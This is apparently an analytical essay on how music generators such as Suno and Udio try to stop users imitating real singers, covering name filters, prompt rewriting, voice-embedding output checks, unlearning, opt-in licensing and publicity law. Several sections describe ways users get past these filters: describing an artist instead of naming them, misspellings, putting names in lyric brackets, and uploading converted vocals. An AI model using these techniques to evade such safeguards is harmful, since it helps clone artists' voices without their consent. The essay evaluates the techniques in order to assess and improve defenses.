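| "a song about the night we saw Marit Dunmore" | Blocks wrongly | Blocks wrongly | Blocks wrongly | Allows | Removes the name |

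An exact list compares the prompt with stored names, letter by letter. It is fast, and it stops casual users who type a famous name correctly, but it misses nicknames, birth names and typing errors. It also blocks people who weren't thinking of a musician, because some artists have ordinary words for names. Examples are the rapper Common, The Chicks and the soft-rock band America, and people want songs about baby chicks and driving across America. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 102,000 songs that users published on Suno and Udio in 2024, found that America was a recurring subject of the lyrics. A company can leave such names off its list, or block them only when they make up the whole prompt, but then "a rap song like Common" gets through.

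Normalizing the spelling blocks the easiest workarounds. The software converts the prompt to lower case and removes accents, punctuation and spaces before comparing it with the blocked names. It can also tolerate small errors by counting edits, the letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one word into another. "Dunmoor" is two edits away from "Dunmore". Udio evidently did something of this kind, since Casini and colleagues found that it matched both "Bjork" and "Björk".

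A filter that ignores spaces and allows misspellings will raise more false alarms, especially for short names. Without its space, "music here" contains "Cher", and "brake" is one edit away from "Drake". A sensible filter would probably allow errors only in long names. But looser matching won't connect "Lonnie Rashid Lynn" with the rapper Common unless somebody adds his birth name to the list.

A misspelling that gets past the filter matters only if the rest of the system can recognize the intended name. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that image generators mostly failed to draw a character when the prompt misspelled its name even slightly. The tests with spaced-out letters suggest that Suno's language models can repair a garbled name, so Suno's filter needs to be stricter about misspellings than a filter for those image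 generators.

A language model can also do the filtering. It can use context to distinguish "common sense" from "rap like Common", and it can identify who sang "Last Boat". It is less likely to recognize a musician who rarely appears in its training text. It might also block a birthday song for a user's uncle because he shares the name Michael Jackson. If the rule is to block every musician's name, the filter also stops songs about musicians, such as a fan's memory of a concert.

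To avoid that, the language model could judge what the user wants. It would allow the concert song and refuse "make the singer impossible to tell from Marit Dunmore". It could also refuse a description without a name if the details seemed aimed at one person. Udio moved in this direction. According to Coelho, by early 2025 it was rejecting sets of tags associated with particular albums, though users could often get a prompt accepted by changing it slightly.

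A prompt may not show what the user intends. A fan who wants Dunmore's voice and a couple who want a waltz for their wedding could type the same words, and a filter would have to allow both or block both. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves more generally that for some language models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. But the proof relies on specially constructed models, so it probably has little bearing on ordinary song requests.

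A language model can rewrite every prompt in more general terms, removing the artist's name, nickname and unusual details without having to sort honest users from dishonest ones. Name replacement, as Suno describes it, is a limited version of this that changes only the name.

The hard part is deciding how much to remove. In the 2024 data, Udio replaced "Taylor Swift" with fourteen tags, including "nocturnal", "longing" and "lethargic", but replaced J. S. Bach with only "classical music, baroque music". A longer replacement gives users more of what they wanted but also preserves more of the artist. At the extreme, a company could turn every prompt into a choice from a fixed menu of genres. That would stop users from steering toward Dunmore with words, but also from asking for a low voice or a pedal steel guitar. A rewriting filter never refuses a prompt, so its mistakes are songs blander than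 the user asked for, and the user may not notice why.

### Many prompts, one voice

Even the genre menu wouldn't guarantee that no song sounded like Dunmore. A filter restricts what goes into the generator, but a song imitates her voice if listeners would take the singer for her, whatever the user typed. Many different prompts can lead to the same voice, and some of them are innocent. If all of this is true, no rule about prompts can rule out her voice without also blocking requests that have nothing to do with her.

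The claim that many prompts lead to one voice needs evidence, because it would be false if an audio model could produce Dunmore's voice only when given her name. The experiments on Udio and MusicGen suggest that a name isn't necessary, at least for imitating style. Removing names from prompts leaves at least three other ways to get an imitation.

The most obvious way around the filter is to describe an artist's music instead of naming the artist. Users don't need musical expertise to do this well, because a chatbot can write the description for them. In *The Name-Free Gap*, GPT-5 wrote all the descriptions. The researchers also checked whether the descriptions were specific to an artist or just improved the music generally. Descriptions written for Billie Eilish brought the clips closer to her recordings than to Ludovico Einaudi's, and the reverse held for his. However, GPT-5 was instructed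 to avoid phrases that would require realistic singing, so these results are evidence about imitating a style but only weak evidence about imitating a voice.

Users of Suno and Udio often put instructions such as "chorus" or "guitar solo" in square brackets in the lyrics. Casini and colleagues found that some users also put artists' names there, as in "verse 2: kanye west", when Suno refused such names in its style field. It is unclear whether this changed the singing. A filter can also check the lyrics for names, but the study of ACE-Step found that even lyrics without names carried some information about the artist into the sound.

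A text filter cannot check uploaded audio. Singing voice conversion software makes one person's singing sound like another's. In *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025), listeners judged whether converted recordings had the right singer's voice. Five systems scored so close to genuine recordings that the difference was not statistically significant. A user could upload a vocal made with such software to a music generator, and screening for known recordings would probably miss it.

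Suno could reply, with good reason, that a filter is worthwhile if it makes imitation rare and inconvenient, even if it can't stop it entirely. Most people on Suno seem to be making songs for fun, and few of them will spend an evening rewording a prompt. Describing an artist instead of naming them is also unreliable. Coelho sometimes had to run the same prompt ten or fifteen times before an artist's traits became clear, and most of the results were generic.

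But the inconvenience only helps if it lasts, and one person can find a description that works and publish it for everyone else. Suno also lets paying users reuse a saved voice, so a single lucky result may be enough to keep imitating a singer. Name replacement reduces the inconvenience somewhat too, because it does part of the describing for the user. A filter is therefore more useful against thousands of casual imitations than against one person who wants a convincing fake for an advertisement.

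### A million prompts

An example with invented numbers shows what "rare" could mean for a popular service. Suppose users submit 1,000,000 prompts, and 2 percent of these, or 20,000, are attempts to imitate an artist. A filter that catches 95 percent of the attempts stops 19,000 and lets 1,000 through. If it also wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the other 980,000 prompts, or 4,900, then about one in five blocked prompts is not an attempt at imitation.

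The company could make the filter stricter. Suppose it now catches 99 percent of the attempts but wrongly blocks 2 percent of innocent prompts. Only 200 attempts get through, but the number of innocent prompts blocked rises to 19,600. For each additional attempt it stops, the filter blocks about 18 more innocent prompts. This may be one reason to replace names instead of refusing prompts. If the filter mistakes a road-trip song about America for a request to imitate the band America, the user gets an unwanted soft-rock song, which is annoying but better than no song.

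The 1,000 missed prompts could produce fewer than 1,000 imitations. If only one in ten produced a convincing likeness, there would be 100. But people who get blocked can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the filter, someone who tried ten times would have about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because the same misspelling will keep failing or keep working until someone changes the filter.

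Some users would get an imitation without wanting one. The original filter passes 975,100 innocent prompts. If one in a thousand of these produced a voice that listeners would take for a known singer's, there would be about 975 accidental imitations, nearly as many as the deliberate attempts that the filter missed. Catching more of the deliberate attempts would not reduce the number of accidental ones.

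The share of prompts that seek imitation is unknown. Casini and colleagues counted 1,000 replaced artist names in 20,519 published Udio songs, or about five per hundred. Artists' names are much more common in image prompts. Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, found that about a quarter of a random sample of 10,000 prompts from users of the image generator Midjourney named at least one artist. Many of these users presumably wanted a general style and would have accepted less than an imitation.

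### Musicians who aren't on the list

A filter that catches 95 percent of requests could still miss every request for a particular musician. The 1,000 names that Udio replaced belonged to 703 artists. The most frequent, the rapper XXXTentacion, appeared only 26 times. The ten most frequent, who also included Drake, Taylor Swift and The Beatles, made up 176 of the replacements. At least 562 of the artists must therefore have appeared just once. A filter that listed only the artists who appeared more than once in this sample would have missed more than half of the requests.

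The true distribution is probably even more spread out, because the study could count only the names that Udio recognized, and the names it missed are more likely to be obscure. The study also included only songs that users had chosen to publish.

A company could copy a much longer list of names from a music database, but the less famous the musician, the more unrelated prompts the filter would block for each imitation request it stopped. Nearly everyone who types "Taylor Swift" means the singer. If an unknown band were called Ferryboat, perhaps two of every 1,000 prompts containing that word would refer to the band, and blocking it would also block the other 998. A language model that uses the context of the prompt could do better, but only if its training data included enough about the band for it to recognize the name.

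Obscurity may give musicians some protection, since a generator can't easily learn a voice that rarely appears in its training data. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimated how many training images an image generator needs before it begins to imitate somebody. For the styles of classical artists in an early version of Stable Diffusion, the threshold was 112 images. For faces, resemblance was close to zero for people with few pictures in the training data, and it rose with the number of pictures.

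There is no good way to convert 112 paintings into minutes of singing. The comparison also fails for people who have recorded a lot without becoming famous. Most listeners have probably never typed the name of Ed Calle, the much-recorded saxophonist, and backing singers can be just as widely recorded and little known. A list of famous names helps musicians least when they have enough recordings for a model to learn from but too few fans for anyone to think of listing them.

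### What image generators have shown

"Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them" reports one of the early systematic tests of name blocking. The researchers asked several image generators to draw 50 copyrighted characters, including Batman, Mario and Elsa. They used GPT-4V, a model that can interpret pictures, to check whether each character was recognizable. It was correct about 82.5 percent of the time.

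The generator Playground v2.5 drew about 60 percent of the characters recognizably when the prompt named them, and about 48 percent when the prompt was a 60-word description without the name. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to get Mario. If users had switched to descriptions, even a perfect name filter would have reduced the number of recognizable characters from this generator by only about a fifth.

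The researchers also had GPT-4 rewrite each name as a more generic request, following instructions they had extracted from OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. For Mario, GPT-4 dropped the name but kept the bushy mustache, the blue overalls and the red cap. In some runs the researchers added a negative prompt, a list of things for the generator to avoid. The table shows how many of the 50 characters were recognizable with the most effective negative prompt, which combined the character's name with ten associated keywords.

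| | No negative prompt | With a negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name as typed | 30 | 21 |
| Rewritten prompt | 14 | 4 |

Rewriting alone cut the number by about half. The rewritten prompts that failed tended to contain more of the words strongly associated with the character, as one would expect if the description had the same effect as the name. The combination worked far better, and users still got roughly what they had asked for. The average score for whether the picture showed the right general thing, such as a cartoon mouse, rose from 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

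These generators are now old. In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues tested 14 generators, most of them newer, for *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026). They used 1,809 prompts covering 201 subjects, including characters, company logos and celebrities. Some prompts named the subject, while others only described it. Most of the researchers work at Sony AI, which belongs to the same group as Sony Music, one of the labels suing Suno.

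Across all 14 generators, prompts with a name produced a recognizable result about 50 percent of the time, and prompts with a description did so 27 to 28 percent of the time. The software that judged the pictures was only 68 percent accurate on a separate set of test images and tended to detect famous subjects too readily, so the exact percentages may be too high. The gap between names and descriptions is still large enough to take seriously.

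Three of the generators, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused nearly every prompt that named a character or a celebrity. Runway's still drew recognizable superheroes from about 40 percent of the longer descriptions and keyword lists. Amazon's did so for 14 to 22 percent, perhaps because they also refused many more of the descriptions. The researchers couldn't tell whether a refusal came from a filter on the prompt or a check of the finished picture, because the companies' error messages didn't distinguish the two. Even so, Runway's results come close to directly demonstrating the argument about inputs and outputs, because its safeguards blocked almost all prompts that named superheroes but didn't keep the superheroes from appearing in the pictures.

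The study also offers some evidence against the worry about lesser-known names. The researchers expected the filters to protect famous subjects more, but the generators refused prompts about popular subjects only 1.2 times as often as prompts about less popular ones. However, a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, had chosen the less popular subjects, so none of them can have been very obscure. The list included Zatanna, a DC Comics superhero, but nobody as obscure as a session musician.

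Su and colleagues generated images in the styles of 110 artists, mainly to test whether software could identify the artist named in the prompt. They also made pairs of images from the same prompt and the same random starting point, one with the artist's name and one without, and measured how similar they were. Identical images would score 1. For the generator SDXL, the average was 0.57 for short prompts and 0.74 for long, detailed ones, so the artist's name made more difference when the prompt contained little else. If music generators work similarly, a name would have the most effect in prompts like the musicians', which contained only a name, and less effect in a long, detailed song request.

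Two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, often barely responded to artists' names. Su and colleagues suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data, and add that the models might still reproduce a style if the user described it. Suno says something similar about its own training. A name filter is nearly unnecessary if the model ignores names, but ignoring names doesn't change what users can get by describing a style.

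### From faces to voices

The image results vary by subject, so their relevance to music depends on which subject a singing voice most resembles. Hoag and colleagues found that descriptions produced recognizable superheroes 47 to 48 percent of the time but celebrities only 7 to 8 percent of the time. Wonder Woman has a tiara, a lasso and a unique costume. The description of the actor Daniel Craig includes short dark hair, piercing blue eyes and a strong jawline, which would fit thousands of men.

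Most voices, like faces, are probably hard to describe in words. A name filter might therefore protect Jason Isbell reasonably well but protect Tom Waits less, because his growl is easy to describe. Musical style is easier to describe than most voices, since genres and instruments have established names, so a filter that removes only names should do least to prevent imitation of style.

The figure for celebrities could overstate how well name filters work. Hoag and colleagues point out that their descriptions of celebrities were fairly generic and that some companies may have taken other precautions with real people's faces, such as removing them from the training data. The same small language model chose the subjects and wrote the descriptions, and a better writer might have described celebrities such as Daniel Craig well enough to get closer likenesses. The test also generated only two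 images per prompt, while a determined user can keep trying.

Measuring this for music would be harder because voices are difficult to judge. In the singing voice conversion challenge, even genuine recordings of a singer scored only about 70 percent for similarity to other recordings of that singer. An imitation that fools listeners 60 percent of the time might therefore be nearly as convincing as the real singer. The researchers gave listeners three reference recordings of each singer instead of one, which they think helped. A test of prompt filters for music should do the same.

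The most successful method from the image studies, rewriting combined with a negative prompt, may not transfer well to Suno because it depends on the generator having learned the name to avoid. If Suno's audio model has never learned who Marit Dunmore is, a negative prompt containing her name would have no effect. Suno would have to steer away from "low, grainy female voice" instead, which would spoil the results for users who want that kind of voice and have never heard of her.

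## Controls other than the prompt filter

A prompt filter has to predict from a few words what a song will sound like. Several groups would put the main safeguard elsewhere. Salvi and colleagues, the Universal researchers who work on singer identification, want software to recognize the voice in a finished recording, much as fingerprinting already recognizes the recording itself. Isbell and his co-plaintiffs want musicians' attributes out of the model. Udio, Suno's rival, plans to let users ask openly for a singer's voice if the singer has agreed and the song stays inside Udio's app. A company could combine all three, and might have to, because each misses imitations that another could catch.

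### How software compares two voices

An output check tests the finished audio for resemblance to a known singer or recording before the user gets it. The usual tool for voices is a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a stretch of speech or singing. Engineers train the network to tell many people apart, which requires it to produce similar numbers for two recordings of the same person even if the words and tune differ. They then use only the numbers, which also work for people who weren't in the training data.

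The software compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose Marit Dunmore's embedding is (3, 4, 0) and the singer on a new Suno song has (4, 3, 0). The products add up to 24 and both lists have length 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A second song whose singer has (0, 3, 4) would score 12 ÷ 25 = 0.48. If the company sets its threshold at 0.7, the first song counts as a match for Dunmore and the second doesn't.

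Choosing a similarity threshold is hard. *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), a listening experiment, used singing-voice software to convert speech into particular people's voices. The copies' similarity to the real person averaged only 0.55 for statements and 0.51 for questions, and the scores varied widely. A threshold of 0.7 would probably have missed most of these deliberate copies. Other embedding models spread their scores differently, so each needs its own threshold.

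For singing, Salvi and colleagues trained a model only on genuine commercial recordings from a collection of 134,826 tracks by 2,000 singers. To identify a singer, they averaged the embeddings of five ten-second excerpts from a song and compared the result with those of known singers. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. It was 4.3 percent on their own collection and 15.6 percent on another collection of genuine recordings. On two collections that included cloned voices, it was 19.2 and 30.3 percent. A model trained on speech did worse on all four collections.

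The results on clones are less bad than they look. In one collection, the error rate ranged from 9 to 36 percent, depending on the cloning method. But when the researchers listened to the clones their model did worst on, these often didn't sound much like the original singer, so it matters little if an output check misses them. The rise from 4.3 to 15.6 percent is more worrying, because both of those collections contain real singing. If the model loses that much accuracy on someone else's collection of real records, it could lose more on generated songs.

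Much of the other research on fake singing is about whether a voice is synthetic at all. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Fullband-Subband Modeling for High-Resolution SingFake Detection*, found that detectors work better on high-resolution audio, because the usual reduction to 16,000 samples per second discards useful high frequencies. Hurt and Yang (2026), in *Which Layer to Trust?*, found that noise, reverberation and compression can change which layer of a network detects fakes best, so a detector tuned on clean recordings may be poorly suited to the files people share.

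Streaming services need detectors like these, but Suno knows its own songs are synthetic and can label them. In August, Shulman announced that Suno would adopt audio watermarks designed to resist tampering. A watermark could help somebody trace a fake endorsement back to Suno, but the singer would still sound just as much like Dunmore.

### Ten thousand comparisons for every song

Nobody knows in advance whom a song might resemble, so an output check has to compare the voice with everyone on its register. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different voices once in 10,000 comparisons. That rate would be about 430 times lower than the 4.3 percent that Salvi and colleagues reported, although they could also lower theirs by setting a stricter threshold and missing more real matches. If the register contains 10,000 singers and the comparisons are independent, about 63 percent of songs that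 imitate nobody would still match someone, because the chance of no false match is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent.

| False matches per comparison | 1 singer in the register | 1,000 singers | 10,000 singers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% of innocent songs | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, most of the songs the check flags could be false alarms. Suppose that users make 1,000,000 songs, that 1,000 of them imitate a registered singer, and that the check catches 80 percent of these. It would flag 800 imitations and nearly 10,000 other songs, so only about 7 percent of the flagged songs would be imitations.

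Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, ran this kind of test on speech, using a register of about 1,100 Japanese voice actors. Kato compared the registered voices with clones of registered actors, with clones and real recordings of 65 freelance actors outside the register, and with 60 voices that a speech generator had created from written descriptions. The table gives the results for a general embedding model trained on English speech and for one trained on Japanese voice actors. The table's clones were made with Seed-VC, a voice-conversion program.

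| Test | General model | Voice-actor model |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of a registered actor scores above the threshold for that actor | 68% | 82% |
| Clone of a registered actor matches somebody else best, above the threshold | 19% | 2% |
| Clone of an unregistered actor matches a registered one | 54% | 14% |
| Unregistered actor's real voice matches a registered one | 49% | 18% |
| Invented voice matches a registered actor | 17% | 12% |

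Kato's results also show that false matches are not independent. With the general model, a clone of an unregistered actor matched about five registered actors on average. If the matches were independent, more than 99 percent of these clones would have matched at least one actor, but only about half did. The false matches must therefore be concentrated among some of the clones, presumably those with ordinary voices that resemble many people's. Assuming independence can overstate how many innocent songs a check would flag, but users whose songs have ordinary voices would be flagged repeatedly.

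The better model made about one false match in 5,000 comparisons. At that rate, a register of 10,000 singers would produce about two false matches per song. Lowering the rate to one in 1,000,000 would require about a 200-fold reduction. A stricter threshold would help, but when Kato tightened it enough to almost eliminate wrong accusations, the voice-actor model's success with clones of registered actors fell from 82 to 57 percent, and the general model's fell from 68 to 14 percent.

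Singers may be easier or harder to tell apart than voice actors, who change their voices for a living. Kato concludes that voice matching can support an investigation but shouldn't trigger penalties automatically. Kato also recommends letting the software abstain in doubtful cases and pass them to a person.

That advice fits a platform that wants to accuse somebody of cloning. Suno has a cheaper option, which is to discard a flagged song and generate another before the user hears anything. If the check wrongly flagged 1 percent of songs, this would add about 1 percent to the computing bill. If it wrongly flagged 63 percent, Suno would need to generate an average of 2.7 songs for each one that passed, which is expensive but not unreasonable. Users who wanted a common type of voice would still lose some of the best examples of it.

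Suno could also check some songs against a shorter register. When its filter replaces "Buddy Guy" with blues tags, Suno already knows whom the user had in mind, so it could compare the finished voice with Guy's alone. A false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 would then be low enough. This seems a fairly obvious addition to name replacement, and it would cover the case that the musicians complain about most, though it would miss imitations that users reach by description or by accident.

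### Soundalikes and a register of voices

Many of the false matches in Kato's test involve people who sound alike. If a young singer has a voice much like Dunmore's, an output check might block songs made with her own voice. Suno could exempt users who have proved that a voice is theirs, but that would not help an unregistered singer who lets somebody else use her voice.

The invented voices are the closest to what Suno's generator produces, since nobody gave the system a recording to copy. Kato counts their matches as false because no voice was cloned. But if listeners would take an invented voice for a musician's, it is an imitation, and she would probably want the check to catch it whether or not the generator had learned from her records.

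Most of Kato's matches were probably not that close, because the two models never flagged the same invented voice. Requiring both models to flag a voice would have removed all of these false alarms, but it would also miss more real clones. The sample was small, at 60 voices.

Human listeners can't easily settle the doubtful cases. Fans may be the most likely to notice an imitation, but they may also be the most likely to imagine one. Kato cites a preliminary experiment in which 56 percent of 798 regular viewers of an online performer thought the performer and a different speaker were the same person, although Kato's software easily told the two voices apart.

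An output check also creates a privacy risk, because its register consists of voiceprints, measurements of a voice that can identify the person. The musicians are already suing Suno under Illinois' biometric privacy law, and they would probably object if it compiled more detailed voice data on them without their consent. A stolen register could also help someone imitate particular singers with a voice generator, since some cloning software uses a voice embedding to set which voice it produces.

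An independent company could hold the register and report only whether a song matched, much as Audible Magic does for recordings. Enrollment could be voluntary, but established artists with managers would probably enroll first. Singers who weren't enrolled would be in much the same position as musicians whose names aren't on the filter's list.

### Leaving singers out of the training data

An output check would have less to catch if the audio model had never learned the singers' voices. A company could leave out every recording by a singer who objects, but it would first have to find them all, including concert bootlegs, guest verses and uncredited backing vocals. It would probably need the same embedding software to identify singers in unlabeled recordings. Users can also reintroduce a voice by uploading it, which matters for v6 because Suno trained that model partly on user data.

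Leaving Dunmore out of the training data should make a close imitation less likely, but a model trained on twenty other low-voiced country singers might still produce a voice similar to hers. Kato's invented voices sometimes resembled real actors, but this is weak evidence because Kato can't rule out that the generator had trained on some of those actors.

Training a model only on a licensed catalog excludes many singers. For singers in the catalog, the license changes who gets paid but not what the model learns. BMG's catalog includes work by Tina Turner, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG*. If Suno trains a model on her licensed recordings, the model can learn her voice as well as it could from copies scraped off YouTube. Singers outside the catalog should be harder to imitate, although the musicians alleged in their amended complaint of November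 2026 that v6 still responds to their names.

MusicGen's developers trained it on about 20,000 hours of licensed music, partly from the stock-music libraries Shutterstock and Pond5, according to *No Encore* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Those libraries are unlikely to include Ludovico Einaudi's albums, yet in *The Name-Free Gap* MusicGen could still produce music closer to his recordings when the prompt asked for music like his. Stock libraries contain plenty of gentle piano music, so MusicGen probably didn't need Einaudi's own recordings to learn the style. A distinctive singing voice should be harder to learn from other people's recordings.

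### Removing a voice after training

Suppose a singer objects after Suno has finished training a model. Retraining it without her recordings would take a lot of time and money. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this by adjusting the finished model's weights until it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data.

Kim and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to apply unlearning to a generator that turns text into music. They chose about 500 Pond5 tracks for a small version of MusicGen to forget and tried two methods:

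- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, changing the weights so that the model predicts the chosen tracks worse.
- Random labeling pairs the descriptions of those tracks with unrelated music, which should break the link between the words and the sound.

The researchers stopped after 10,000 steps of the first method and 1,000 of the second, because continuing would have ruined the model. They then measured the Fréchet audio distance, which compares a batch of generated music with a batch of real music. A lower distance means the generated music is more like the real music.

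| Model | Distance for the tracks to forget | Distance for other music |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| After gradient ascent | 3.9 | 9.5 |
| After random labeling | 3.9 | 9.9 |

A good method would greatly increase the distance for the music the model is supposed to forget and leave the distance for other music unchanged. Instead, the distance rose by about 16 percent for the music to be forgotten and roughly doubled for the other music. On another measure, the broad type of music the model produced stayed at least as close as before to the tracks it was supposed to forget. These results are poor, even though the other music came from a collection that MusicGen had never trained on, which may have made the model's output for that music easier to damage.

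The experiment also doesn't show how well removal would work for a singer's voice. Kim and colleagues tried to remove particular recordings, and they scored the model on the prompts attached to those recordings. A model might pass that test and still produce Dunmore's voice when a user described it in other words.

It is also unclear how much to remove, because her voice shares most of its features with other low, grainy voices that users may reasonably want. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty and suggest that musicians and copyright experts should help draw the line between influence and infringement. For now, retraining the model without the singer's recordings looks much more dependable than trying to remove her voice after training.

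### What artists opt in to

Under licensing deals, an opt-in service keeps a list of the artist names that users may request, rather than a list of blocked names.

Suno's November 2025 deal with Warner has the most detailed public terms of any of its agreements. Artists and songwriters decide whether and how new AI-generated music uses their "names, images, likenesses, voices, and compositions", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. That list doesn't mention training on their recordings, so a Warner singer may be able to stop Suno from offering her voice to users while v6 is still trained on her records. Engadget's *Warner Music drops lawsuit against AI music platform Suno* said that Warner hadn't explained how the opt-in would work.

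BMG's August 2026 announcement is vaguer and doesn't mention voices or likenesses. It promises that artists and songwriters "who choose to participate" will have their rights protected and be paid for their music. Read literally, this protects only those who join, although BMG presumably didn't mean that artists who decline would lose their rights. The deal also settles Suno's past use of BMG recordings and songs.

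Suno hasn't built much on these permissions yet. Brody, its product chief, told Axios that opt-in products built around artists are "phase two" of its partnerships. The singer Ali Gatie already lets fans remix his songs on Suno by changing the lyrics and the production.

Udio's plans go further. Users will be able to make remixes, covers and new songs with the voices of artists who opt in, and Udio will credit and pay those artists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement*, from April 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* describes a mode that could play a song in the style of a different artist. Udio calls the service a "walled garden" because users can't take the songs out of it. This should limit fake advertisements and streaming fraud, though people can still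 record the audio as it plays.

Under an opt-in system, if Dunmore lets Udio's users request her voice and her rival refuses, Udio still has to recognize requests for the rival, including those that describe her without naming her. Udio also needs a model that can connect a name or other label with a particular voice. Suno says it avoided making that connection when it trained its own model.

A company with one singer's consent may still face a complaint from another who sounds like her. Kato describes a company that clones one actor with permission and then faces a claim from a second actor whom the clone happens to resemble. Matching software could easily identify the clone as the second actor and make an honest company look guilty.

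### Whose consent counts

The opt-in deals leave out many artists. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno when BMG signed. Universal has since made an agreement with ElevenLabs (2026), a company known for synthetic voices, for a separate platform that will offer "personalized vocal experiences" with participating artists. Independent musicians can join Suno's program if they release music through Believe or TuneCore, but many use other distributors. Some artists who could take part don't want to. Schmahl, writing for the music-equipment site Gearnews, mentions that the manager Guy Oseary has publicly said his artists are holding out, and wonders whether enough others will agree.

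A label that controls a recording could license it without any AI company ever learning who the session players and backing singers are. If the opt-in covers only the credited artist, nobody asks the backing singers for consent, even though a model can learn from their voices too.

Isbell and colleagues argue that a label can't consent for a performer unless she has separately licensed her identity, which they say typically happens for merchandise. Labels seem to accept much of this in practice, since Warner and BMG both present their deals as giving artists a choice. Musicians' groups have wanted firmer promises. In Britain, the Council of Music Makers called on music companies to get artists' and writers' consent before including their music in any AI deal (Complete Music Update, 2024). After Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, the Music Artists Coalition asked how the two companies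 would handle consent and divide the money (Music Business Worldwide, *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*).

SAG-AFTRA, the union for American recording artists, has a contract with the record labels that requires clear and conspicuous consent, minimum pay and details of the intended use before a label releases a recording with a digital copy of an artist's voice. The contract ends on 31 December 2026, according to HITS Daily Double's *SAG-AFTRA, Record Labels Reach Pact Covering AI*.

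Even if the parties renew the contract unchanged, it would do little about Suno. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence Agreement* defines a "Digital Voice Replica" as something created "exclusively from recordings featuring the voice of that individual Artist". The output of a generator trained on tens of millions of recordings by many people doesn't seem to fit. The definition also covers only copies that are meant to recreate the artist's voice and that carry the artist's name. It would cover a label's clone of its own singer on a new single, but probably not an unnamed voice on a Suno song that happened to sound like her.

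### Checks on uploaded and saved voices

Suno's consent check applies to Voices, a feature that puts a subscriber's singing voice into generated songs. The company introduced it with version 5.5 in March 2026. The user supplies between 15 seconds and 4 minutes of audio and then reads a short phrase aloud, according to Suno's help page *Voices*. Suno checks that the user said the right words and compares the spoken phrase with the singing to confirm that both come from the same person. The user also ticks a box to affirm that they have the rights to the voice.

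This check compares one voice with only one other, so it avoids the scale problem, and a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 does not rise. Requiring a random phrase also prevents someone from passing the check by playing an old interview with Dunmore.

Matching speech with singing is difficult, though. Kato cites a test in which ten voice actors each performed five character styles. An embedding model had an equal error rate of 2.6 percent when it compared recordings in the same style, but 25.1 percent across styles. If talking and singing differ that much, Suno has to either reject many honest users or accept some people who only resemble the singer. Cloned speech may be a bigger weakness, because software can copy a voice from seconds of audio and make it read any phrase. Suno's help page doesn't mention a test for synthetic speech.

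Before OpenAI creates a custom voice, the voice actor has to record a set phrase giving consent, and the voice on that recording must match the sample. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a similar check, in which the cloning model doesn't start until software has recognized the speaker's consent phrase.

Suno's phrase shows that the singer was present, but apparently not that she knew what the recording was for. A bandmate could ask Dunmore to read a line into a phone and then tick the box himself. A spoken statement of consent would make that harder, though a good enough voice clone would get past either kind of phrase.

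Users can also create a voice from a song in their Suno library. The musicians' lawyers did something like this when they saved the vocals from "Feather Count", the song made from The Chicks' name, and reused them in advertising jingles. None of the lawyers' own voices could have matched a generated country trio, so the identity check either failed or didn't apply. They may have used Style Personas, an older feature for reusing a song's sound. Suno has kept it in the same menu, perhaps without an identity check.

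A voice that passes the check can still end up in other users' songs. Suno's *Voices FAQ* says that only the account holder can create songs with a saved voice, but that if she publishes one and allows remixes, other users can remix or cover it, and her voice can appear in the results. She agrees to remixes in general, without hearing the words that a stranger will have her voice sing.

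## What the law protects: a name, a voice or a style

Suno has argued in court that even a close imitation doesn't infringe the copyright in a recording. Section 114(b) of the US copyright statute supports this argument, since it lets anyone make a new recording from independently produced sounds, even if these "imitate or simulate" those of an older one.

But if a band remade "Last Boat" with a singer who sounds like the invented Marit Dunmore and sold the result to a car company for a commercial, Dunmore herself might be able to sue. Her claim would rest on the right of publicity, a state-law right that varies a lot across the country. The best-known precedents on imitation concern advertisements from the 1980s, and courts have barely begun to apply them to AI.

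### Three advertisements

In 1985 the agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a Ford television commercial. Her manager refused. The agency licensed the song, hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The commercial did not use Midler's name or picture.

A trial judge ruled against Midler, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived her case in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). It held that a company breaks California law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The same court had ruled against Nancy Sinatra in 1970 over a tire commercial that used a soundalike version of "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'". The *Midler* judges explained that Sinatra had claimed rights in the song and its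 arrangement, while Midler claimed only her voice.

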